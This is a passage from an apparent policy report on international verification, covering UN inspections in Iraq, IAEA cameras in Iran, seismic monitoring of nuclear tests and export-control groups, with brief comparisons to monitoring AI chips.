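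Butler called the claim that he had handed over control "completely false". He told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he had reduced UNSCOM's use of intelligence help in 1998 and refused some proposals because they could have compromised its integrity. He also accused Ritter of inventing a meeting between Butler and the US secretary of state, and of implying he had been on an inspection he never joined.

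Ekeus had left by 1998, so he could not settle who controlled the scanners that year, but he insisted that the UN had run them in his time. He condemned the hidden antennas as "a fatal lack of judgment" by those who had ordered them. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports that he went further in July 2002, saying that the United States and other powers had used the inspections for their own ends. He also said the Americans had wanted to know where Saddam Hussein was hiding, which would help anyone who wanted to target him. Ekeus did not make clear which incidents had happened under him and which under Butler.

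Some of these accounts are compatible. American officials said they had given the relevant intercepts to Butler and his American deputy, so Butler could have received reports that Ritter never saw. Ritter's most serious charge, that American planners used his team's discoveries to choose targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, remains unproven. He believed it because the bombs hit sleeping quarters at a barracks that he said only his inspectors had known about. Butler doubted it because the Pentagon had many other sources.

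Butler's admission is more persuasive, because it reflected badly on the body he led. He said he knew that members of his staff had passed reports and assessments to their home governments, and that he was not talking about Americans. Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, recalled in The New Zealand Herald that one colleague had made too many copies of documents and that others had visited their embassies at night, against the rules. Recruiting from many countries did not make UNSCOM neutral, because each government could use its own people to get what it wanted.

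Iraq's suspicions were therefore at least partly justified, but they do not explain most of its resistance. Iraq had obstructed inspections since 1991, five years before either operation began. It stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the press reports. Ekeus recalled that routine monitoring of known factories had caused few complaints, and that confrontations came when inspectors searched places Iraq had not declared. Iraq had tolerated the camera system that the Americans had allegedly rigged, but resisted the inspections most likely to uncover weapons.

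The disclosures did more damage in New York. Russia was already calling for an end to UNSCOM, and the reports strengthened its case.

### New rules for UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a UN panel chaired by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, recommended closer monitoring by a more independent body. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was unlikely to be hostile to the inspectors. The Security Council acted on much of the panel's advice in December, when it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999).

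Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman. His April 2000 organisational plan changed who employed the inspectors and how they handled intelligence (United Nations, 2000).

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government |
| Salaries | Lending governments paid most of them | The UN paid them |
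| Experts whom governments provided free | Common | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Incoming intelligence | Through several channels, in Blix's impression | Through the chairman and one office |
| Outgoing intelligence | Exchanges with states such as Israel | None |
| Monitoring equipment | American technicians installed and ran some of it | UNMOVIC's own technical division was responsible for it |

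Ekeus objected to calling UNMOVIC more of a UN operation than UNSCOM, since Iraqi money financed both. He was right about the source of the money, but it still mattered that the UN, rather than their governments, now paid the inspectors. An inspector whose career and salary depend on a government has more reason to do it favours than one who works for the UN. Blix promised to enforce the difference, and *Anticipating Inspections*, by Scoblic and Rice, quotes him as saying that if he found staff working for other agencies, "I will throw them out".

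The rule on one-way intelligence was harder to apply strictly. A government might have information about thousands of buildings, so UNMOVIC would have to indicate which subjects interested it. Asking about one factory reveals that it is under suspicion. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, where the United States had a permanent seat. Blix contrasted this with the IAEA, whose agreements with individual states require it to keep their information confidential.

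The new rules on equipment were less strict than those on staff. Amorim's panel had wanted every monitoring device, including its power unit, to have specifications and to be bought independently where appropriate. Under Blix's plan, UNMOVIC would install and maintain its own equipment but could still get it with governments' help. Those changes would have made it harder for a foreign technician to add an antenna in Iraq, but they might not have revealed one built in by the manufacturer.

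### Why Iraq let inspectors return

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for more than two years. In June 2000, Blix thought the Iraqis were probably watching to see whether UNMOVIC would be a true international body or another group of officials on loan. But he suspected they cared even more about sanctions and American bombing. The Council had offered to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated, but Iraq wanted them lifted permanently. According to RFE/RL, Blix told reporters a year later that Iraq had apparently expected the sanctions to crumble without having to make any concessions.

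Iraq was still complaining about spies two weeks before it agreed to readmit inspectors. In a letter of 2 September 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, Iraq's ambassador to the UN cited Ekeus's interview as evidence that Americans had entered UNSCOM posing as experts (Aldouri, 2002). Between the letter and the agreement, President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that action would be unavoidable if Iraq did not comply.

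The threat of invasion explains Iraq's decision much better than UNMOVIC's staffing rules do, because the rules had been public since 2000, while the threat grew sharply in 2002. Richard Haass, who had advised the first President Bush, likewise thought that Iraq had cooperated with UNSCOM only because it feared an American-led attack. The reforms were not enough on their own, but they may have helped by making it easier for Russia and France to support inspections and by letting Iraq accept a new body rather than take back UNSCOM.

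The inspectors returned for four months. Robert Kelley, a former deputy in the IAEA's Iraq team, said in Uttryck Magazine's *Twenty years since the invasion in Iraq* that the Iraqis cooperated "very, very much" in 2002. An American-led coalition still invaded in March 2003. According to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, the group that searched Iraq after the invasion found no weapons of mass destruction.

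UNMOVIC had dealt with much of the problem of divided loyalties, but it could not stop a powerful member of the Security Council from disregarding its work. For a state deciding whether to admit neutral inspectors, that may be as discouraging as the hidden antennas.

### The attack at Karaj

The IAEA began its dispute with Iran from a stronger position than UNSCOM's because it had long employed its own inspectors and Iran had agreed to its monitoring. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted more inspections and cameras in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran suspended the additional inspections but let the cameras continue recording, and said it would hand over the recordings only if the deal came back into force.

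Some of these cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged the workshop. Iran blamed Israel and removed the workshop's four cameras, as Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports. When the IAEA examined them on 4 September, one was missing its data storage unit. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the unit had simply vanished, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

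Iran alleged that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the sabotage. Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, notes that Iran gave no evidence. The IAEA denied the charge, explaining that its cameras stored their pictures in a sealed unit and did not transmit them from the site, so nobody could watch the workshop live unless the camera contained a hidden transmitter. The agency had not received the stored recordings since February either.

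The explanation was convincing about the camera, but it did not rule out a leak from the agency. The IAEA had received recordings before February, and its inspectors had been inside the workshop. Someone on its staff could have described the layout to a foreign government, much as Butler's staff had passed on reports from Iraq. There is no public evidence that this happened at Karaj, and examining a camera could not have shown whether it did.

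Because the storage unit was missing, the agency could not recover a record of the work at Karaj, and Iran could not use the recording to support its allegation.

### Letting Iran examine a camera

For almost six months Iran refused to let the agency replace the cameras. Grossi travelled to Tehran in November and returned without an agreement. He warned that the IAEA was close to losing "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of what Iran had been making. Without that record, inspectors could not account for centrifuges that Iran might have built and moved elsewhere.

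Iran and the IAEA settled the matter on 15 December. The agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information about it. Iranian security and judiciary officials would analyse the camera on 19 December with the agency's inspectors present, and the agency would then install replacements at Karaj (IAEA, 2021). Iran's atomic energy spokesman, quoted in the headline of *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (Sinaiee, 2021), presented this to the Iranian public as a condition that Iran had won. Grossi showed journalists a camera of the same type, according to The Jerusalem Post.

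This was a sensible way to handle the objection that a camera might have a hidden function. Iran could check the camera for a transmitter itself instead of relying on the agency's word, while the inspectors could watch to make sure nobody tampered with it. Iraq had no such arrangement for the American relays, although a similar examination might have exposed the antennas.

Examining a sample of the cameras proves little about the rest unless the host can choose the sample. Even random sampling, as proposed for FlexHEG devices, can easily miss a single altered device. If the agency had brought five cameras and let Iran pick one at random to dismantle before installing the other four, Iran would have had an 80% chance of missing a single altered camera. If the agency had brought 20 cameras and let Iran dismantle 16, that chance would have fallen to 20%.

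The agency installed the new cameras before the end of the month. In January 2022 Iran moved the work to Isfahan, and the agency put cameras there too. So the examination restored only part of the monitoring, because Iran continued to withhold the recordings, though the agency might be allowed to see them later.

Iran accepted the same kind of camera within days of examining it, which suggests that it either no longer feared a hidden transmitter or had never feared one much. But the recordings gave Iran leverage in the talks on reviving the nuclear deal, and no technical explanation could reduce that leverage.

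### The removal of the cameras

In June 2022 the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 deal, including those at the Isfahan workshop. It left in place about 40 others, which its basic agreement with the agency required.

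Iran described the 27 cameras as a gesture of goodwill that the agency had failed to appreciate, and did not need to claim that they were used for spying. The cameras had not changed since Iranian officials examined the sample, but Iran's relations with the states on the board had deteriorated.

The IAEA reinstalled some cameras at Isfahan in 2023, but it could not reconstruct what Iran had made while they were gone. That September Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as states may do under their agreements with the IAEA. A state can use this right to exclude inspectors it suspects of spying, but it can also use it to remove the inspectors who know its programme best.

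In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to justify the attacks. This accusation was closer to a use objection than the complaint about Karaj, because it concerned the agency's published findings rather than a secret function in its equipment. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the inspectors left.

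Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to some Iranian sites from August 2025, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. But in November the agency reported that it had still not been able to inspect the bombed enrichment plants or verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Later that month, the IAEA's board passed another resolution critical of Iran, and Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void.

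An agreement on AI chips would face the same difficulty if it relied on cameras, meters or network gateways inside data centres. A host government can disconnect this equipment whenever it decides the agreement no longer serves it, but it cannot switch off the seismic stations in other countries that would detect its nuclear tests. Disconnecting a monitor does at least warn the other parties. The IAEA knew at once that Iran was removing the agency's cameras, whereas UNSCOM's leaders said they had not known about the antennas that the Americans had reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's equipment.

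## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, so other states can look for tests from outside the testing country, without relying on equipment that the host can disconnect, as Iran could with the cameras in its own workshop. Seismologists have used these vibrations to look for secret tests since the 1950s. The United States paid for much of the early work to learn what Soviet weapon designers were doing. The same technology now supports a shared network with stations in the United States, Russia and China. In February 2026 Washington used the network's data to accuse China of a secret test. Scientists elsewhere could check the claim but could not determine whether it was true.

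### Locating and identifying an event

Earthquakes and explosions both send out P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side. The gap between their arrivals gives the distance to the source. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and S waves at 4.5, an event d kilometres away produces a gap of:

d ÷ 4.5 − d ÷ 8 seconds

S waves take 160 seconds to travel 720 kilometres and P waves take 90, so they arrive 70 seconds apart. A 70-second gap therefore places the event on a circle with a 720-kilometre radius around the station, and circles from three stations meet at roughly one point.

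Some stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, which reveals its direction, so even a single array can give a rough location. Arrays also detect weaker signals than a single seismometer can. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that sensitivity increases at best with the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 instruments can at best detect a signal a quarter as strong as one instrument can.

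An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger S waves. An event 20 kilometres underground cannot be a nuclear test, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. Seismologists can also compare a new signal with older ones from the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

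These methods work less well on small events. Background noise can mask the S waves, and the nearest stations may be the only ones that record anything.

### From the Geneva experts to Vela Uniform

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a nuclear test ban. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspectors to visit suspicious sites, could detect and identify underground explosions as small as about 5 kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT).

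American scientists measured more underground tests that autumn and concluded that the experts behind the agreement had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. Soviet negotiators suspected that Washington wanted an excuse to avoid a ban. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter raised another problem, now called decoupling. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would pass much less energy into the rock and could look like a far smaller explosion. Seismology was then a small field with few good instruments, and neither side had enough data to convince the other.

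The US Department of Defense began a research programme called Vela Uniform that year to improve detection of underground tests. The US Air Force already ran a secret detection network, but Vela Uniform paid for an open one. By the late 1960s, about 120 stations in some 60 countries had identical American instruments and accurate clocks. Local institutions ran the stations, and anyone could buy copies of the records.

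The stations also recorded earthquakes, which gave other countries a good reason, unrelated to weapons, to take part. The records showed that most earthquakes happen along narrow belts, which became important evidence for plate tectonics. But the Soviet Union and China hosted none of the stations, so open records were not enough to bring in the states that most needed monitoring.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

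In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva adopted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments from both blocs and from neutral states appointed its members. The group had no power to negotiate a test ban, so its scientists could keep working after test-ban talks broke down in 1980.

The group's members disagreed about how much data to share. The Soviet Union long preferred to exchange only summaries, such as the arrival time and strength of each signal. A summary leaves out the waveform, the full record of how the ground moved, so the recipient has to trust the sender's interpretation. The Soviet Union agreed to exchange waveforms in 1986, and the group's joint technical tests became more ambitious.

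| Test | What the participants tried |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchanging mainly summaries of signals |
| 1991 | Exchanging waveforms too, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| From 1995 | Sending continuous data from the main stations to a single centre near Washington |

By the time governments agreed on a treaty, their own scientists had been running trial versions of the monitoring system for over a decade. This made many of the disputes that led ISO to reject Simon and Speck less likely, because the ISO delegates had been asked to approve a finished American design.

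### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists also helped open the Soviet Union to monitoring. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. The US government was not a party to the agreement. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan.

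At first the American stations had no explosions to record, because the Soviet Union had paused its tests. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The stations therefore could not verify anything about Soviet tests directly. They did show that high-frequency waves travelled unusually well through the rock there, so monitors could hope to detect smaller explosions than many had assumed. Their presence also weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow American instruments near its test site.

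The rock under Kazakhstan was at the centre of another dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held it up in the US Senate. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, and the relationship varies with the local rock. Two widely used formulas, with Y as the yield in kilotons, are:

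Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude without a correction would give a yield of about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. Nevada lies over hotter rock that absorbs more of the seismic waves, so a test there has a lower measured magnitude at distant stations than a Soviet test of the same yield.

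American officials applied a correction, but experts disagreed about its size. In 1988 each government let the other measure the yield of one explosion at its own test site. The results supported the seismologists who had argued for a larger correction, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990. The shared measurements resolved much of the accusation because the dispute was about a physical quantity that both sides could measure together.

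### The International Monitoring System

Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in January 1994. They ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement the conference required (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*), but the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a month later. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, has since built the treaty's International Monitoring System.

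The complete system will have 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, and 80 that detect radioactive particles or gases, plus 16 laboratories to analyse samples. As of February, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes a newer facility, an American station in Antarctica certified in October.

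The university's engineers designed that station, shipped about eight tons of equipment to it and now run it and 21 others. A rival therefore has to accept data from equipment that Americans built and control, just as the United States has to accept data from Russian and Chinese stations. Several features make such data easier to accept.

The facilities will be in 89 countries. If one state faked its data to hide an event, stations in neighbouring countries would probably still record it, at least if it was large. A state could also switch off its station, but each station must be online at least 98% of the time, so a long gap would be obvious.

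Stations digitally sign their data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed on the way to Vienna. Gustavus Simmons and other cryptographers at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, had worked on this problem since the 1970s, when the United States was considering placing sensors on Soviet territory. Encrypting the data would have prevented the Soviet Union from seeing what the equipment was sending. A signature leaves the data readable, so the host can check it for secrets and the recipient can check it for forgery. Simmons also found that someone could hide a message inside the signature, a kind of leak that Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is also designed to prevent. As with a TPM, a valid signature does not prove that the measurement is genuine, which is another reason to have many stations.

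The data centre in Vienna publishes lists of the events it finds. Every member state can also get the original recordings, so a government that distrusts the centre's software can analyse them with its own. The general public does not have the same access, although researchers can apply for data.

Member states, not the CTBTO, decide whether a state has broken the test-ban treaty. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to them. This makes the CTBTO less threatening to a state that fears its findings, but it also means the organisation cannot settle a dispute by ruling on it.

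### China's part in the network

China's share of the system is 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. By early 2018, the CTBTO had certified five of the stations, two of them seismic. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a Polish analysis, notes that the US government accused China in a 2020 report of blocking access to its seismic sensors. The CTBTO confirmed at the time that data from all five stations had stopped in 2018, but linked the interruption to the end of the certification process. It said the data had resumed in August 2019, once operating contracts were in place. Both accounts may be partly right. Either way, the host can stop the data, and in this case did so for about a year.

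China was more willing to accept shared instruments than other states' intelligence. During the treaty negotiations, it opposed letting a country demand an inspection based on information that only its own agencies held, since few countries could match American satellites and sensors. The final text lets states use such information if they gathered it lawfully, but at least 30 members of the treaty's 51-member executive council must approve an inspection.

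### The accusation of a secret test in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as President Trump had announced in October 2025.

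The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had not detected any event with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, described a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) traces to the shared network's station PS23, in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO then confirmed that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, so the organisation could not tell what had caused them. Its two statements are compatible, but Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the events at first.

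The accusation was now specific enough for others to check. Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute that grew out of an array the United States and Norway agreed in 1968 to build, reported that it had also found the signal. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they can be in an explosion. But small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

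The location is just as uncertain. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin think tank SWP, nevertheless places the source beneath the site. It suggests that a nuclear explosion caused the first signal and the collapse of the resulting cavity caused the second. That is possible, but neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR claims to know the location or the cause so precisely.

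NORSAR estimated the apparent yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. According to a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences report cited by Liang, decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used decoupling, the real yield could have been from 60 tonnes (3 × 20) to 600 tonnes (15 × 40). SWP argues from a similar estimate of 200 to 400 tonnes that the explosion was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments are much smaller. But that estimate assumes a decoupled explosion, so it cannot be evidence that the event was one rather than an earthquake.

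Ivan Kitov, a Russian seismologist, searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June using a method that compares the data with the waveforms of known events in the area. It can find signals about ten times weaker than the standard method can. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day and in places with a history of seismic activity, which suggested mining and other industry. He did not identify a test, but he also did not examine the 09:18 signal separately, and his method may miss an event that only one station recorded clearly.

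Satellite images were no more conclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They warn that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. The United States may have better evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it had any intelligence beyond the seismic data, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

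The shared data did not settle the accusation, but they made it much harder for either government to control what others believed. If Washington presented the magnitude 2.75 signal as proof, the Norwegians and others would point out its weaknesses. Beijing could not dismiss the signal as an American invention, because the station was in Kazakhstan and the recording was held in Vienna. The data also showed that a large, ordinary underground explosion was very unlikely. Governments still disputed whether there had been a small or well-hidden one, and on that question they relied on secret intelligence and their opinion of China.

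### Inspections that nobody can yet demand

Under the treaty, members could ask China to explain the event, or the executive council could send inspectors to look for radioactive gases and other traces. States could also announce large chemical explosions in advance so that nobody mistook them for nuclear tests. But none of these measures is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. China, the United States, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

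Inspectors visiting Lop Nur now would also find practically no argon-37, one of the gases they look for. Its radioactivity halves every 35 days, so it would have halved about 59 times between June 2020 and the accusation. Inspectors could still drill for longer-lived residues, but they would need to know where to drill.

The United States and China have begun to talk directly outside the treaty. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* that the Trump administration is pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. China and Russia had declined an earlier American invitation to send observers to the Nevada site. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in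 September 2026 to study what a decoupled test would look like. If Washington shared those recordings, foreign seismologists could use them to reassess the 2020 signal.

The CTBTO rehearses the inspections it cannot yet carry out. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in an exercise in Namibia, with some playing inspectors and others the inspected state. Discussing the exercise in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that nobody could foresee every problem by planning on paper.

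### Why seismology had an easier task

The network is the most successful example in this report of rivals sharing a verification technology, but it began with advantages that an AI chip mechanism would lack. Vela Uniform served American intelligence, but host countries never had to accept its seismometers in order to buy something they needed, and the seismometers could not disable anything. The standing objection therefore did not arise. Host countries also had their own use for the records.

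The test ban is less neutral than the instruments that monitor it. The United States carried out 1,054 tests before it stopped and China only 45, so a ban preserves an American lead in test data. China still signed the treaty and hosts monitoring stations, which suggests that a state can accept monitoring even when the rules favour its rival. But China signed after completing its final series of tests, and it has never ratified the treaty.

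Governments did not need to trust American seismometers either, because any country with competent engineers can build its own, and the waves from a large explosion cross borders whether or not the tester cooperates. China could use its own instruments on its own soil to check an American claim about a Russian test, but it could not check a location report from an Nvidia chip this way, because only that chip holds the key that signs the report. Satellites can see the heat from a data centre, but this reveals little about what its chips are computing.

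The thirty-eight years between the Geneva experts' meeting and the treaty also helped, because scientists spent much of that time testing instruments and arguing over the same data. Governments that want an AI agreement quickly cannot count on a similar period of technical work.

The treaty's most demanding provisions have also never been used. States have agreed to share seismic recordings, mostly from places far from their test sites, but no government has yet had to decide whether to admit an international inspection team to Lop Nur or Nevada after 30 other countries voted to send one.

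## Export-control groups that admitted former targets

The standing objection is central to the history of export-control groups, although it did not arise over seismometers. Members founded these groups to deny technology to other states, and later admitted some of those states. Russia joined the successor to a committee that the West had directed against the Soviet Union, and India joined three groups of a kind it had condemned for decades. China belongs to one such group but campaigns against how the whole system works.

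### The end of CoCom

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to restrict Western trade with the Soviet Union. It grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had a staff of about 20 in an annex to the American embassy in Paris, where delegates met every week (Lipson 1999, *The Reincarnation of CoCom*).

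CoCom kept three lists, for nuclear items, munitions and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, or to let any member sell a listed item to a communist country. They also used paperwork to verify where goods went. The buyer's government issued a certificate before the goods left, and its officials later confirmed that the goods had arrived. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies, and that such lists tend to grow until enforcement weakens and members start to defect.

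After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government decided that the embargo was holding back Russia's market reforms and the conversion of its arms factories. At a summit in Vancouver in April 1993, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. CoCom's other members wanted more exports and resented American dominance of the committee. The members agreed that November to close CoCom, which ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

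CoCom's members could have enlarged it instead of closing it. NATO outlived the Cold War, and CoCom was already turning towards the spread of weapons in general. But the former targets regarded the committee as a Cold War relic. In March 1994, a Russian news agency ran the headline "Russia wants no reformed CoCom, but completely new body" (cited by Lipson). That is almost purely a standing objection, and the members could meet it easily because they had only a small office to close.

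### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Disagreement over admitting Russia almost prevented the new body's creation. Russia had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and in December 1994 the United States reportedly pressed to start without it. The Europeans refused because they thought a group without such a large arms exporter would be neither effective nor legitimate. Washington gave way in June 1995. Russia formally joined the talks in September, three months before the participants agreed on a framework, so it had a limited part in writing the rules.

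The first full meeting, in April 1996, broke down over undercutting, in which one member sells what another has refused to sell. Most delegations wanted the seller to tell the others when it issued the licence, but Russia wanted to tell them only after the sale. Russia backed down in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. A member that approves an export "essentially identical" to one that another has refused in the past three years must now inform the refusing member within 60 days.

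| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement at its founding |
|---|---|---|
| Declared target | Communist countries | No state or group of states |
| Members | 17 Western allies | 33 states, including Russia and other former targets |
| Control lists | Munitions, nuclear and industrial items | Arms and dual-use items, with CoCom's lists as the starting point |
| Decision on a sale | Any member could veto it | Each government decides for itself |
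| Openness | Secretive | Public rules and a website |

The technical core of CoCom's control lists survived in the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Arrangement's official history, former CoCom members kept using the old lists nationally until the new ones were ready. Russia tolerated similar lists because it was no longer their target and no other member could veto its exports.

The founders declared that they were not acting against any state, but they had not given up denying exports. To qualify for membership, a country had to follow "responsible" export policies towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The institution had lost its original character for Russia, but an Iranian official would have had much less reason to think so. China was also left out. According to a reviewer of Lipson's article, Japan had hoped that China would be a founding member, but the United States had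 never expected it.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG* lists the Soviet Union among them, so the two superpowers were setting nuclear export rules together while CoCom was still restricting exports to the Soviet Union. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and neither was the target of the nuclear rules.

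India, the target of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls, objected that a few states had given themselves the right to nuclear weapons and denied civilian technology to the rest. Secrecy was a minor part of the problem, since the group had published its guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. From 1992, its members would supply reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to countries that placed all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. Indian officials could see from the text that India would have to open its weapons programme to inspection to qualify.

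The suppliers changed the rule for India in September 2008, allowing it to buy foreign fuel and reactors for its civilian nuclear programme. Bano's *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* describes India as the first country allowed to trade with the group's members under such an exemption while keeping its nuclear weapons. US pressure helped bring about the change. The Diplomat's *Can India Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) quotes an account of US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice making at least two dozen calls to press allies. Squassoni's *Missed Opportunity* (2008) called the waiver a serious blow to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and blamed "enormous pressure" from President Bush.

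Some members tried to attach a condition afterwards. New Zealand said it expected the waiver to become void if India tested another weapon, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the waiver only requires members to consult each other if one of them asks. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the group decides by consensus, so a single friendly government could stop it from cutting off India's trade.

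India then tried to join the groups it had criticised. Sood's *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* traces India's interest in all four main groups to the waiver. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, in 2018. The NSG, which had changed its rules for India, still has not admitted it.

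### A former outsider with a veto

As a member of the NSG since 2004, China could have blocked India's waiver in 2008, but it did not. It took a harder line when India applied for membership in May 2016. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, asked doubtful members not to block a consensus. Four days later, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to oppose even a formal discussion of new members at a meeting there on 9 June.

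The group's full meeting in Seoul ended on 24 June without a decision. China's negotiator, Wang Qun, said members had to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed. The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up* quotes him as saying the rule was made "not by China, but by the group as a whole". India's supporters disagreed, since the group treats treaty membership as a factor to consider, not a requirement.

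India had also been outside the treaty in 2008, so the rule alone cannot explain why China became stricter. Membership is a larger concession than permission to trade because it would have given India a veto, which it could have used to keep Pakistan out indefinitely. Pakistan, a close partner of China, had applied shortly after India with strong Chinese support, according to Firstpost's *Wuhan spirit fails to break NSG deadlock*.

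Whatever its motive, China was now defending the entry rules of a suppliers' group against an applicant that considered them discriminatory. A state that objects to such rules as an outsider may come to support them once it helps apply them.

### China's resolution at the United Nations

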